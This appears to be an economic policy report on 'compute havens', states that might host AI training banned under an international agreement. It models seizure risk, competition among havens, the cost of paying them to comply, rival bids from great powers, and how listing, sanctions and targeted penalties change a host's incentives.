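The table below works out the cost of a yearly risk that the host seizes or closes the site. It assumes that the loss is total and comes before that year's income. The site costs $44 billion and has no value after four years, and investors would want 10 percent a year if there were no risk. The return they demand follows from a short formula:

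return demanded = (1 + return without risk) ÷ (1 − yearly risk) − 1

With a 10 percent risk, that is 1.10 ÷ 0.90 − 1, or 22.2 percent. The last column, which excludes interest, is for a customer that pays in advance for four years of computing it values at $10 billion a year.

| Yearly risk | Chance of lasting four years | Return investors demand | Yearly income needed, after running costs | Most a customer would prepay |
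|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 100% | 10.0% | $13.9 billion | $40.0 billion |
| 5% | 81% | 15.8% | $15.7 billion | $35.2 billion |
| 10% | 66% | 22.2% | $17.7 billion | $31.0 billion |
| 20% | 41% | 37.5% | $22.9 billion | $23.6 billion |

The columns for investors and customers are alternatives, because who bears the loss depends on the contract. Customers who pay monthly lose at most a month's rent, and the owner bears nearly all the risk.

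At 2.4 billion rented chip-hours a year, a 10 percent risk adds about $1.60 to the price of each chip-hour, and a 20 percent risk adds about $3.80. Spread over three years, April's markup on restricted servers in China came to $2.30 per chip-hour. An evader might have to pay both the markup and the added price for risk, since scarce chips would still be expensive in a haven.

There is no good estimate of the actual risk that a host would cut off a cluster's power. Of the four governments that sold power to bitcoin miners, two (Kazakhstan's and Ethiopia's) cut most or all of the supply within a few years. If half of all hosts did that within four years, the yearly risk would be about 16 percent. That figure rests on only four cases, and Kazakhstan meant its cutoff to be temporary. Good government, which customers of tax havens seem to value, should lower the risk. Sanctions or a military attack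 could close the site even if the host kept its word.

The risk would also change from year to year. A host that wanted to sell the chips would gain most by acting soon after they arrived, while one that wanted a diplomatic reward might wait until a training run was nearly finished and other governments were most worried.

### Which customers could accept the risk?

A private developer would have the least protection. Courts in its home country would be unlikely to enforce a contract for a training run that was illegal there, and its government would not complain on its behalf. But if the developer only rented the cluster, it might not need the host to honor the agreement for long. If the yearly risk of losing the site were 10 percent, the chance of losing it during a 100-day training run would be under 3 percent, compared with 34 percent over four years. The developer could also keep copies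 of the unfinished model in another country. Finding someone willing to own the chips would be harder.

A state-backed firm could solve more of these problems. Its government could provide the loans and insurance, send builders and operators, and threaten to cut off trade or aid if the host broke the contract. But the host would then have a foreign government's representatives running a strategic site on its territory. Vernon, quoted by Eden, saw this as a general problem with multinationals, which he called "conduits through which other sovereigns exert their influence". If the firm's government had signed the agreement, it could not openly object to a seizure without admitting what the cluster was for.

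A great power could protect the host from other countries and deter it from changing the terms, but would probably expect a better price in return. Paltseva and colleagues studied Oman, the UAE and Qatar, where American troops arrived between 1980 and 1994. Oil companies produced faster in fields they started after the troops came, and the governments' share of the profits fell. Three countries are weak evidence, but the pattern fits the earlier one in reverse. A protected haven might keep its tenant for longer but earn less from it each year.

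Great powers also have less need for a haven than other customers. A great power that stayed outside the agreement could train at home, where it has its own electricity and police. One that had joined might want a site beyond the reach of inspectors, but discovery would do it far more harm than it would do a private developer. The most likely exception is a power that can't import enough chips itself, as China can't today. It could use a host country that could still get them, though only until the exporting countries found out who the tenant was.

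## How do a haven's profits change when others open, close or are paid to comply?

If only one state offered developers an escape from an AI agreement, it could charge them most of what the escape was worth to them. If other states offered the same thing, the fee would fall toward the cost of power, land and risk. Each haven that closes leaves more business for the others and lets them charge more. A coalition that wants to pay havens to stop would therefore do better with one joint offer than with separate deals, and better still if it paid before anyone had built a cluster.

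### One, two or five havens

In a hypothetical example, hosting 100 MW of AI compute costs a government $100 million a year. About $60 million of that is electricity at American prices, and the rest covers land and the risk of trouble with other countries. The developer willing to pay the most would give the host almost $700 million a year for 100 MW, in addition to paying for its own chips and buildings. To fill each additional 100 MW, the havens have to lower the yearly fee per 100 MW by $100 million for every developer. Each government chooses its capacity based on what the others are building.

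| Open havens | Capacity of each | Yearly fee per 100 MW | Yearly profit of each |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 300 MW | $400 million | $900 million |
| 2 | 200 MW | $300 million | $400 million |
| 3 | 150 MW | $250 million | $225 million |
| 4 | 120 MW | $220 million | $144 million |
| 5 | 100 MW | $200 million | $100 million |

A lone haven stops at 300 MW because filling 400 MW would lower the fee to $300 million and its profit to $800 million. Two havens can't hold back capacity like this unless they trust each other. With five havens, the fee is half what a lone haven charges, and each government makes a ninth of the profit a lone haven would.

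If the havens had empty data centers and customers didn't care which one they used, two havens would be enough to bring the fee down to cost. In practice, competition would lower the fee more slowly, since a large site takes years to build. If chips were scarcer than hosts, most of the premium would still go to whoever owned the chips.

Customers' need to trust a haven discourages very low fees. Bucovetsky (2014), in *Honor among tax havens*, models havens that must convince clients they will keep their promises, and finds that this requirement determines both the price of sheltering income and the number of havens. Konrad and Stolper (2016), in *Coordination and the fight against tax havens*, add pressure from other governments. A haven that earns little will give in to pressure, so clients avoid it, which leaves it earning even less. If that pressure cost each haven in the table $120 million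 a year, however much it hosted, five havens would all lose money, while four would make $24 million each. More pressure would close more of them, but closing the last one would take pressure that cost it over $900 million a year.

### Why the last haven costs the most to close

Elsayyad and Konrad (2012), in *Fighting multiple tax havens*, calculate the cost of paying havens to close. Their model has two havens and one large player, such as the OECD, that can pay them. Some clients will use only one of the havens, perhaps because of its language or location, and others go wherever the fee is lower.

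Suppose two havens would earn a total of $1 billion a year, after costs, if every client paid the most it was willing to pay. Of that, 30 percent would come from clients who will use only the larger haven, 10 percent from clients who will use only the smaller one, and 60 percent from clients who will use either.

The larger haven can always earn $300 million by charging the maximum fee and keeping only its loyal clients. It will never charge less than a third of the maximum, because it would then earn less than a third of $900 million, or $300 million, even if it won all the flexible clients. The smaller haven can charge just under a third of the maximum, attract 70 percent of the business and earn about $233 million. In equilibrium both havens vary their fees unpredictably, but they earn these amounts on average.

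If the larger haven closes, the smaller one can charge 70 percent of the clients the maximum price, and its profit triples to $700 million. If the smaller one closes, the larger one earns $900 million. The order and form of the offers therefore matter a lot.

| How the coalition pays | Larger haven gets | Smaller haven gets | Total per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One offer, valid only if both accept | $300 million | $233 million | $533 million |
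| Larger haven first, then the smaller | $300 million | $700 million | $1,000 million |
| Smaller haven first, then the larger | $900 million | $233 million | $1,133 million |

The joint offer is cheapest because neither haven can hope to be the only one left. It could still fail if each haven expected the other to refuse. Elsayyad and Konrad suggest a small payment to any haven that accepts when the other doesn't. If the coalition has to approach the havens one at a time, they advise starting with the haven that has the most loyal clients.

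Paying each of the five havens in the earlier table its current profit in a single joint offer would cost $500 million a year. But closing them one after another would cost $100 million for the first, then $144 million, $225 million, $400 million and finally $900 million, or almost $1.8 billion in total. This calculation extends the argument beyond the two havens in the original model and assumes that the early ones don't hold out for a better price.

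Tax havens provide partial evidence. In April 2009 the G20 governments threatened sanctions against any haven that didn't sign at least 12 treaties on sharing bank information, and havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy*, tracked deposits in 13 major havens, country by country. A treaty reduced deposits from the partner country by about 11 percent, but most of that money moved to havens that had no treaty with that country. Two years after the crackdown began, total deposits in havens were unchanged. Havens also met their quotas partly by signing treaties with each other, and these made up nearly a third of the 2009 total.

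This supports the prediction that business moves to the least cooperative havens. The study measures deposits rather than profits, so it doesn't test whether those havens raised their fees. Some of the deposits belonged to companies that weren't evading tax.

### Does the model fit AI compute?

Elsayyad and Konrad assume that the surviving haven can take every client at once, which is possible for a bank but not for a full data center. If one of two havens with 200 MW each closed, the other would still have only 200 MW. In the invented example, its fee would rise to $500 million per 100 MW and its profit would double to $800 million, before it had built anything. The last haven would therefore still become expensive to buy out, despite its limited capacity. But the closure would halve the compute available to evaders, and the coalition could keep it at that level by blocking new chips.

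The owner of the closed haven's chips could also ship them to the haven that is still open, and the coalition's payment would then achieve very little. To prevent this, the buyout would need to include the chips, or at least put them under inspection.

For AI compute, the model understates the value of closing only some havens. In the model, closing one of two havens always leaves the coalition worse off, because its own residents pay higher fees at the other. An AI coalition would welcome higher fees for evaders. The conclusion that buying out havens one by one is never worthwhile also doesn't apply to AI, because it assumes the coalition gains only tax revenue, and preventing a dangerous training run could be worth far more. But a single open haven might be enough for that run, so the coalition would still care a lot about the last one.

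### The smallest offer that works

A government will accept an offer only if it is worth at least what the government expects to earn as a haven. Suppose a state could build one of two havens and earn $400 million a year. Construction would take three years, the chips would last four, and the government thinks the plan has a 50 percent chance of working. It discounts future money at 10 percent a year.

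The state expects to earn $200 million a year in years four to seven, which is worth about $476 million today. Seven yearly payments of $98 million are worth the same, so anything above that should be enough. If the only other haven had already closed, the state would expect $900 million a year, and the minimum payment would rise to $220 million.

The coalition could replace some or all of the cash payment with other benefits. If compliance brought the state a lawful 200 MW site from the third year, power and land would earn it about $40 million a year, and the cash payment could fall to $72 million. If the state also taxed the site's profits at 15 percent, it might earn $160 million a year from a site on a long-term contract. That income is worth $501 million today, so the coalition wouldn't need to pay any cash. Chip access, which the United States gave the UAE in return for security conditions,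 costs the coalition little because the recipient buys the chips. A promise of military protection might also substitute for money, though its value is harder to estimate.

### Norway's payments to Guyana

In 2009 Norway offered Guyana, which is about 85 percent forest, $250 million if it kept yearly deforestation below 0.056 percent from 2010 to 2015. NICFI's *Guyana*, a page from Norway's forest initiative, explains that payments shrink gradually above that rate and stop at 0.1 percent. Norway pays for the previous year's results. According to CGD, a development think tank, Norway had at one point approved $115 million but delivered only $65 million. The total has since reached about 1.5 billion Norwegian kroner.

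*Evidence that a national REDD+ program reduces tree cover loss* (2019) compares tree loss in Guyana with a statistical estimate of what it would have been without the program. Loss was 35 percent lower than the estimate while the payments lasted, and it rose after they ended. Guyana disputes the finding about the rise, according to Mongabay's *Guyana refutes findings that deforestation skyrocketed after REDD payments stopped* (2019).

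The payments also weakened the effect of rising gold prices on forest loss in Guyana, where gold mining is the main cause of that loss. Rising chip rents could similarly give a haven more reason to stop complying, so a payment that was sufficient when a coalition agreed to it might be too small after rents doubled. Compliance would also be harder to verify than in Guyana, because satellites can measure a forest but can't detect what a data center is training.

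### Would payments encourage threats?

If a coalition pays states not to become havens, a government with no such plans has a reason to pretend it has them. *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad, 2013) studies a similar problem, in which a buyer wants a forest owner to leave the trees standing. The buyer is content while the forest stands, so he puts off paying. If the owner were sure to cut, the buyer would pay at once, but then the owner would wait for the money and the buyer could put off paying again. In equilibrium, neither is certain to act, so the owner sometimes destroys a forest that was worth more to the buyer than to the owner.

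In this model, the owner gains by making cutting more profitable, because the buyer is then more likely to pay. A government could do the same by licensing a site or signing a preliminary deal with a developer. *Questioning emissions-based approaches for the definition of REDD+ deforestation baselines* (Dezécache, Salles and Hérault, 2018) raises this worry about actual forest payments, warning that countries with little deforestation might forecast a great deal of it and so collect large payments for doing nothing.

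One response is to reward every compliant state, so that threatening to become a haven earns nothing extra. NICFI, Norway's forest initiative, defends paying countries like Guyana on similar grounds, since loggers and miners shut out elsewhere could move there. Paying 30 possible hosts $98 million a year each would cost $2.9 billion a year, about a quarter of what a single 1 GW site earns on a long-term contract. But a uniform reward pays most states more than is needed to keep them compliant and may still be too small for the most tempted one. If the reward is chip access, Belfield expects some resentment of a system that allows some states a dangerous capability and denies it to others.

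Spreading payments over time lets the coalition stop paying if a state breaks the agreement. Satellites would probably reveal a large site during construction, so a state that took the money and built anyway would lose most of the later payments. Chips are harder to take back, but Belfield describes a design in which each chip needs a regularly renewed digital certificate and slows down or stops without one. Access to such chips would then work like a continuing payment, though the design still needs research and a host might refuse to buy them. With any continuing payment, the state may stop complying when the payments end.

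A coalition can pay a state less to comply if it makes the offer early. The state in the example would accept $476 million before construction. Once the site was running and the income looked certain, four years of that income would be worth nearly $1.3 billion. This gives the coalition a strong reason not to wait, although some early payments would go to states that would never have built anything.

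The coalition could also ignore threats that a state can't carry out. Few governments have a gigawatt of spare firm power, and fewer could get the chips. Threats to host small clusters would be more believable, which is another way a low cap makes an agreement more expensive to maintain.

### When a rival power makes a better offer

A great power outside the agreement could pay a state to host a cluster, or just to stay out of the agreement. The state could then make the two sides bid against each other. If the coalition valued the state's restraint at $2 billion a year and the rival valued the cluster at $600 million, the state could demand about $600 million from the coalition, six times the $98 million it would otherwise accept.

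The coalition's membership therefore matters more than the details of its offers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty in which the United States and China lead the coalition together and are the first members of its governing council. That would put the two most likely bidders on the same side.

If China stayed out, it would have plenty of money to bid with. AidData's *China’s massive overseas lending portfolio shifts course* counts $2.2 trillion in Chinese loans and grants between 2000 and 2023, across all sectors. Some Chinese money already goes into data centers and related projects abroad. GZERO Media reports that Kenya is building a 5,000-acre technology city near Nairobi with Chinese funding, and that the Chinese company Range IDC has committed $5 billion to a data center in Batam, Indonesia. According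 to DFRLab (2026), Chinese companies increasingly sell networks, data centers and applications as a bundle, in coordination with state policy banks. A country that has bought one part has reasons to buy the rest, and switching suppliers becomes expensive.

None of this shows that China has paid anyone to evade AI rules. The projects look like ordinary commercial and diplomatic expansion, and AidData says the details of China's development-financed AI exports "remain elusive". Chinese operators' projects outside China made up only 1 percent of the investment that Richardson and colleagues recorded. China's main weakness as a bidder is its own shortage of advanced chips. It could offer loans, construction and diplomatic support, but a state that wanted the best hardware would still need the coalition.

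Even so, the possibility of a Chinese offer may already have improved Washington's terms. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many chips about 150 countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, could buy. Critics said the rule would push these countries toward Chinese suppliers, according to CFR's *Trump’s AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025). The Trump administration dropped it days before it was due to take effect, partly to allow large sales to the Gulf. The administration also wanted the business for American companies, so fear of China can't fully explain the decision.

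The United States would be a much more dangerous rival if it were the one outside the agreement. It could offer a haven money, protection and the best chips, which would leave the coalition with little to withhold.

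## Would haven revenue exceed the cost of listing?

No published study appears to measure whether a compute haven would earn more than it lost by being listed, so the estimates below are rough ones made for this report. Under mid-range assumptions, a microstate hosting 20 MW would gain about $11 million a year, and an energy exporter hosting 500 MW would gain about $210 million. A Gulf-sized economy hosting 1 GW would lose about $1.6 billion. If sanctions followed the listing, all three would lose money.

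The closest studies do not appear to compare a host's fees with its losses. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interests if the state thinks the harm from losing control of such a system would outweigh the benefit of winning the race. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers an agreement from the perspective of the countries that sign it. Lancieri, in *AI regulation*, examines how countries and companies use AI rules strategically to protect their interests.

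### The model and its inputs

A host's gain depends on how much compute it has, how much money it keeps from each gigawatt and whether the site stays open:

yearly gain = capacity × (host revenue per GW + host's share of the premium per GW) × chance that the site is running

Its cost has three parts:

yearly cost = income lost to listing + lawful AI business forgone + output lost elsewhere for lack of chips

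The low case in the table combines the haven's smallest gains with its largest costs, and the high case does the opposite.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Microstate: GDP and haven capacity | $2.4 billion, 20 MW | same | same |
| Energy exporter: GDP and haven capacity | $83 billion, 500 MW | same | same |
| Gulf economy: GDP and haven capacity | $661 billion, 1 GW | same | same |
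| Host revenue per GW | $0.2 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Premium per chip-hour | none | $2.30 | $5.70 |
| Host's share of the premium | – | 10% | 25% |
| Chance that the site is running | 59% | 77% | 88% |
| Income lost to listing, share of GDP | 0.5% | 0.2% | none |
| Output lost for lack of chips, share of GDP | 0.2% | 0.05% | none |
| Lawful compute lost, microstate and exporter | same as haven capacity | same as haven capacity | none |
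| Lawful compute lost, Gulf economy | 5 GW | 5 GW | 1 GW |
| Host revenue per GW of lawful compute | $0.8 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |

The GDP figures are IMF forecasts for Seychelles, Turkmenistan and the UAE in 2026. They illustrate realistic sizes, and nothing suggests that any of these countries plans to become a haven. Turkmenistan's figure is especially uncertain, since the World Bank put its GDP at only $50 billion in 2025.

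In the low case, the host earns revenue only by selling power and land. In the middle case, it also taxes profits. In the high case, it does all of this and also owns a third of the site, which the developer gave it in return for permits and power.

The middle case spreads April's markup on restricted servers in China over three years, which gives a premium of $2.30 per chip-hour. Investors facing a 10 percent yearly risk would need about $1.60 of that. The middle case assumes the host gets a third of the remaining 70 cents, or about 10 percent of the whole premium. The high case spreads October's markup over five years. Both cases assume that the site's owner bought the chips at ordinary prices, perhaps before an agreement took effect, rather than from a trader at a markup.

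With a 10 percent yearly risk of closure, the chance that a site is still running averages 77 percent over its four years. The low case uses a yearly risk of 20 percent, and the high case uses 5 percent. The main danger for investors was the host itself, while the main danger for the host is that the tenant leaves, the chips fail, or another government closes or attacks the site. There are no good estimates of either danger, so the same range is used for both.

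The middle case assumes that listing cuts capital inflows by 1.3 percent of GDP in each of four years, and that the country loses 5 cents of income a year for every dollar of lost inflow. The low case assumes a fall of 2.6 percent of GDP and adds a credit squeeze in the first year. The high case assumes that banks ignore the list, roughly as several older studies of grey-listing found.

**Lawful business.** A microstate or energy exporter could offer the same electricity to a lawful tenant, so hosting unregulated compute costs it at least what that tenant would have paid. Even a small country like Costa Rica, which gets 98 percent of its electricity from renewable sources, hopes to attract data centers by offering a smaller carbon footprint, according to GZERO Media. For the Gulf economy, the assumed loss is a campus like Abu Dhabi's.

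The figure in the row for output lost to a lack of chips is a guess. It covers local companies, hospitals and universities that could no longer buy new AI hardware.

### Three hosts

The table gives the results in millions of dollars a year.

| Host | Gain, middle case | Cost, middle case | Balance, low | Balance, middle | Balance, high |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Microstate, 20 MW | 21 | 10 | −30 | +11 | +90 |
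| Energy exporter, 500 MW | 520 | 310 | −920 | +210 | +2,250 |
| Gulf economy, 1 GW | 1,040 | 2,650 | −8,510 | −1,610 | +4,310 |

Every host loses in the low case and gains in the high case, so the model alone does not show whether revenue would exceed the cost of listing. Both cases are unlikely because each requires every input to go the same way. In the middle case, the microstate gains 0.5 percent of GDP and the exporter 0.3 percent, while the Gulf economy loses 0.2 percent. These amounts are small for a national economy, but $210 million could matter a lot to a finance minister who is short of dollars.

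The case for a gain is weakest for the microstate. Most very small states burn imported fuel, so they would make little or no margin on electricity. They also tend to depend on a few foreign banks, and losing one could do far more damage than an average from larger countries suggests.

In the middle case, the microstate breaks even at about 7 MW and the exporter at about 250 MW. The Gulf economy would need about 2.6 GW, because hosting one site would put a 5 GW lawful campus and a much larger economy at risk.

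The hosts also differ in the premium they need. With no premium at all, the microstate would come out $2 million ahead and the exporter would almost exactly break even. But investors wouldn't build in a risky place without a premium, so neither outcome would happen in practice. The Gulf economy would need a premium of about $11 per chip-hour if it kept 10 percent, nearly five times April's markup. If it kept 25 percent, it would need $4.40, which is less than October's markup, so a Gulf state with a strong bargaining position could conceivably profit.

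### Which inputs change the answer?

The next table changes one input at a time from the middle case, again in millions of dollars a year.

| Change | Microstate | Energy exporter | Gulf economy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No change | +11 | +210 | −1,610 |
| Host collects no tax on profits | +2 | −20 | −2,080 |
| Host also gets a third of the site free | +25 | +560 | −920 |
| No premium | +2 | 0 | −2,040 |
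| Host keeps 30% of the premium | +28 | +640 | −760 |
| No lawful AI business to lose | +15 | +310 | −610 |
| Lawful tenants would have paid tax on profits | −1 | −90 | −4,610 |
| Sanctions follow the listing | −23 | −950 | −10,870 |

Local ownership helps the host only if it gets its stake cheaply. A one-third stake in a 1 GW site costs nearly $15 billion. If the site's value falls steadily to zero over four years, the stake is worth about $7.3 billion on average. A 10 percent yearly risk of losing it is then an expected loss of about $0.7 billion a year, which cancels the extra revenue from ownership. A haven would do better to demand free shares, or to collect taxes and leave the hardware risk to others.

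The premium matters more to a host that can tax it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the same point about lawful data centers, for which tax rates matter more when profits are high and power costs matter more when profits are low. A government that expects only a small premium should care mostly about its electricity price, while one that expects a boom should insist on a share of the profits.

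If lawful tenants would have paid ordinary taxes, losing their business is enough to leave the exporter worse off. The Gulf economy would still lose about $600 million a year even if it had no lawful AI business to lose. If the listing did no damage but the campus was still lost, the Gulf economy would lose about $290 million. A Gulf state would therefore avoid a loss only if banks ignored the listing and its lawful partners stayed.

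Access to AI could also become more valuable, and the exporter's gain disappears if being cut off costs it 0.3 percent of GDP a year instead of the assumed 0.05 percent. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal for an international body to certify states. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A haven's hospitals and banks might then lose the AI services they use as well as the chips, and its tenant would lose most of its customers. The European Union already bars AI systems that break its rules from its market. Imported AI services also go out of date without regular updates from the provider, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out, so stocking up beforehand would help only for a while. If AI adds as much to growth as many governments hope, being cut off would probably cost more than 0.3 percent of GDP a year.

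Sanctions affect the result most. The calculation assumes that they reduce capital inflows by 13 percent of GDP a year, five times the upper estimate for a grey listing, and that this reduction costs the country 1.6 percent of GDP in income. The assumed reduction is extrapolated from payments to Iran and North Korea, and sanctions on oil or gas sales could do much more harm. Even without that additional harm, an 18 percent chance of sanctions would eliminate the exporter's expected gain, and a 32 percent chance would eliminate the microstate's.

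The chance is probably higher than that if an agreement bans dangerous training runs. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that signatories would regard the risk from AI as comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments that believed this would be unlikely to stop at publishing a list. But an agreement that only required disclosure would give them less reason to impose sanctions, and a large gas exporter might escape sanctions either way.

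The economic model leaves out the danger that a forbidden AI model poses to the host. A government that took this danger seriously might refuse to host it at any price, though a small state could reason that the developer would find another host anyway.

### Do the states with least to lose also have the least power?

The cost of listing and the electricity supply both grow with the size of the economy, so states able to host a large cluster also have much more to lose in absolute terms. Whether a host breaks even depends on its haven capacity relative to its GDP. In the middle case, a host with no other AI business needs roughly 3 MW of haven capacity for every $1 billion of GDP. The table applies that rule to seven of the fifteen potential hosts compared earlier.

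| Country | GDP, 2026 | Break-even capacity | Share of average electricity demand |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bhutan | $3.9 billion | 12 MW | 1% |
| Paraguay | $64 billion | 190 MW | 6% |
| Turkmenistan | $83 billion | 250 MW | 9% |
| Kuwait | $147 billion | 440 MW | 4% |
| Kazakhstan | $398 billion | 1,190 MW | 8% |
| Norway | $652 billion | 1,960 MW | 12% |
| UAE | $661 billion | 1,980 MW | 10% |

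For fourteen of the fifteen countries, the break-even capacity is between 4 and 12 percent of average electricity demand. Nauru, the smallest economy, and the UAE, one of the largest, both break even at about 10 percent. Size alone therefore gives a state little advantage. The incentive is strongest for states that have a lot of spare power relative to their income and no lawful AI business.

Bhutan is the clearest outlier because it has a lot of hydropower and a very small economy. However, it depends on Indian electricity in winter, so India could close a cluster there without help from other governments.

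Paraguay may have the strongest incentive to host unregulated compute among countries with normal access to foreign finance. Its bitcoin miners already use over 700 MW, nearly four times its break-even capacity, and their contracts end in December 2027. If a forbidden cluster took over that power, Paraguay would gain about $430 million a year in the middle case, or 0.7 percent of GDP. The chance of sanctions would have to be nearly 50 percent to cancel out that gain. But the government is courting lawful AI companies, and a tenant that paid ordinary taxes would bring in most of the same money with much less risk.

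GDP also understates what poor countries could lose. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research linking grey-listing to cuts in foreign aid and development bank lending, and Ethiopia probably needs both more than Norway does. The UAE could also lose its lawful campus, which raises the capacity it would need to break even from about 2.0 to 2.6 GW. The same kind of loss would deter Malaysia and Saudi Arabia.

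Small states can host only small clusters, but this is less reassuring if the cap is low. A developer using a microstate's 20 MW of servers could still complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about four months.

### States already under sanctions

A heavily sanctioned state already bears most of the listing costs counted in the model. It gets little foreign lending, cannot lawfully import advanced American chips and has no prospect of hosting Microsoft or Google. Even in the low case, it would gain about $120 million a year per gigawatt. In the middle case, an energy exporter with 500 MW would keep all of its $520 million.

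One of Belfield's arguments also fails for these states, because they have no access to advanced chips. Belfield expects countries that dislike a system of chip controls to join it anyway to keep their access. These states would join only if other governments offered to restore theirs.

Venezuela comes closest to the mid-sized energy exporter in this argument. It has a GDP of about $124 billion and an estimated 7.5 GW of stranded hydropower, and it spent years under American sanctions. Any sanctions relief would give it something to lose again. If sanctions cost it 1.6 percent of GDP, ending them would be worth about $2 billion a year, roughly twice what it would earn from a 1 GW haven in the middle case. Governments that want to prevent a haven there could offer to lift sanctions, although they may have imposed them for reasons they care about more than AI.

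Iran has a larger economy, about $310 billion, and even less to lose from a listing. But it is at war with the United States and Israel, and has shown how easily missiles can damage data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite one estimate that war insurance in the Gulf rose to $5 million per $100 million of coverage after the fighting began. At that rate, insuring a $44 billion site would cost $2.2 billion a year, about twice the host's middle-case gain. A site in Iran would presumably cost more to insure, and insurers might refuse to cover it.

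Russia is the most capable exception. Its economy is more than four times the size of the UAE's, it exports energy, and its nuclear weapons would discourage an attack on the site. A state this powerful may be more interested in training its own AI than in collecting fees, in which case the threat of listing would be irrelevant. Even so, it could rent out capacity to foreign developers and, judging by the model, would have little financial reason to refuse.

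Chips are the main obstacle for all of these states. Buyers from Russia and Iran shop in Shenzhen's unofficial chip market, according to a trader in HardverFokusz.hu's *Hatszoros áron árulják az Nvidia chipjeit Kínában* (2026). The trader described them as private individuals, and the article gives no indication of how much they buy. A 500 MW site would need about 24,500 eight-chip servers. At the Chinese black-market price of $3 million each reported by 方, these would cost $74 billion, or nearly 60 percent of Venezuela's GDP. At the American price, they would cost about $13 billion. A sanctioned government could hardly fill a large data center this way without help from a chip-producing state.

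A small cluster is more realistic. Computing power equal to 5,000 H100s takes about 200 of the same servers, which would cost $600 million at the December price and could exceed a cap of 10²⁶ operations in 19 months. A sanctioned government could afford that if it thought the resulting model was worth having. It would have more trouble running the cluster as a business, since foreign customers might break the law by paying for access. The most likely outcome is therefore a small cluster that the government uses itself, or a larger one that a friendly great power equips.

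### Who in the country gains?

A decision can make a country poorer but its rulers richer. A few people can easily control the income from a single site, because it may come from one tenant and pass through one state company, while the costs of listing are spread across exporters, borrowers and families who receive money from abroad. There is no data on how rulers would share in a haven's income, so the following argument is based on an example.

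Suppose the energy exporter's rulers take 20 percent of the haven's income and bear 2 percent of its costs. If sanctions follow, the country gains $520 million a year from the site and loses $1,470 million, a net loss of $950 million. The rulers receive $104 million and lose $29 million, so they still make $75 million. With those shares, they profit as long as the national cost is less than ten times the national gain.

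The Gulf states may be different because their ruling families and governments own much of the economy, including the companies that want American chips. If these owners bore 20 percent of the costs as well as receiving 20 percent of the income, their position would match the country's, and they would lose about $320 million a year in the middle case. Extensive state ownership would then make them more cautious.

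A government's interests also differ from the country's over time, because most of the fees arrive while the chips are new, but lost investment continues to lower income after the site has closed. In the middle case, the exporter loses $4.3 billion of foreign capital over four years. If nothing replaces it, the country would keep losing about $216 million a year. It made $850 million from the haven during those four years, so the gain would be gone about four years after the site closed. A president who expected to leave office before then could ignore these later losses, take a large advance payment, and leave a successor to deal with the listing.

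Voters can narrow the gap if they know about the deal. They would notice power cuts or higher bills, but they might never see the contract or learn why a foreign bank had closed its accounts. A government that publishes its data-center contracts and puts the income in the national budget has much less room to profit at the country's expense. A developer breaking an international ban would probably prefer a more secretive government.

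Penalties aimed at decision-makers could therefore work where a national listing failed. In the exporter's case, asset freezes and travel bans would deter the rulers if they expected to lose more than $75 million a year from them. That is less than a tenth of what sanctions on the whole country would cost it. Such measures would work less well against rulers who kept their money at home or with a friendly power, and rulers already under personal sanctions would have little more to fear.
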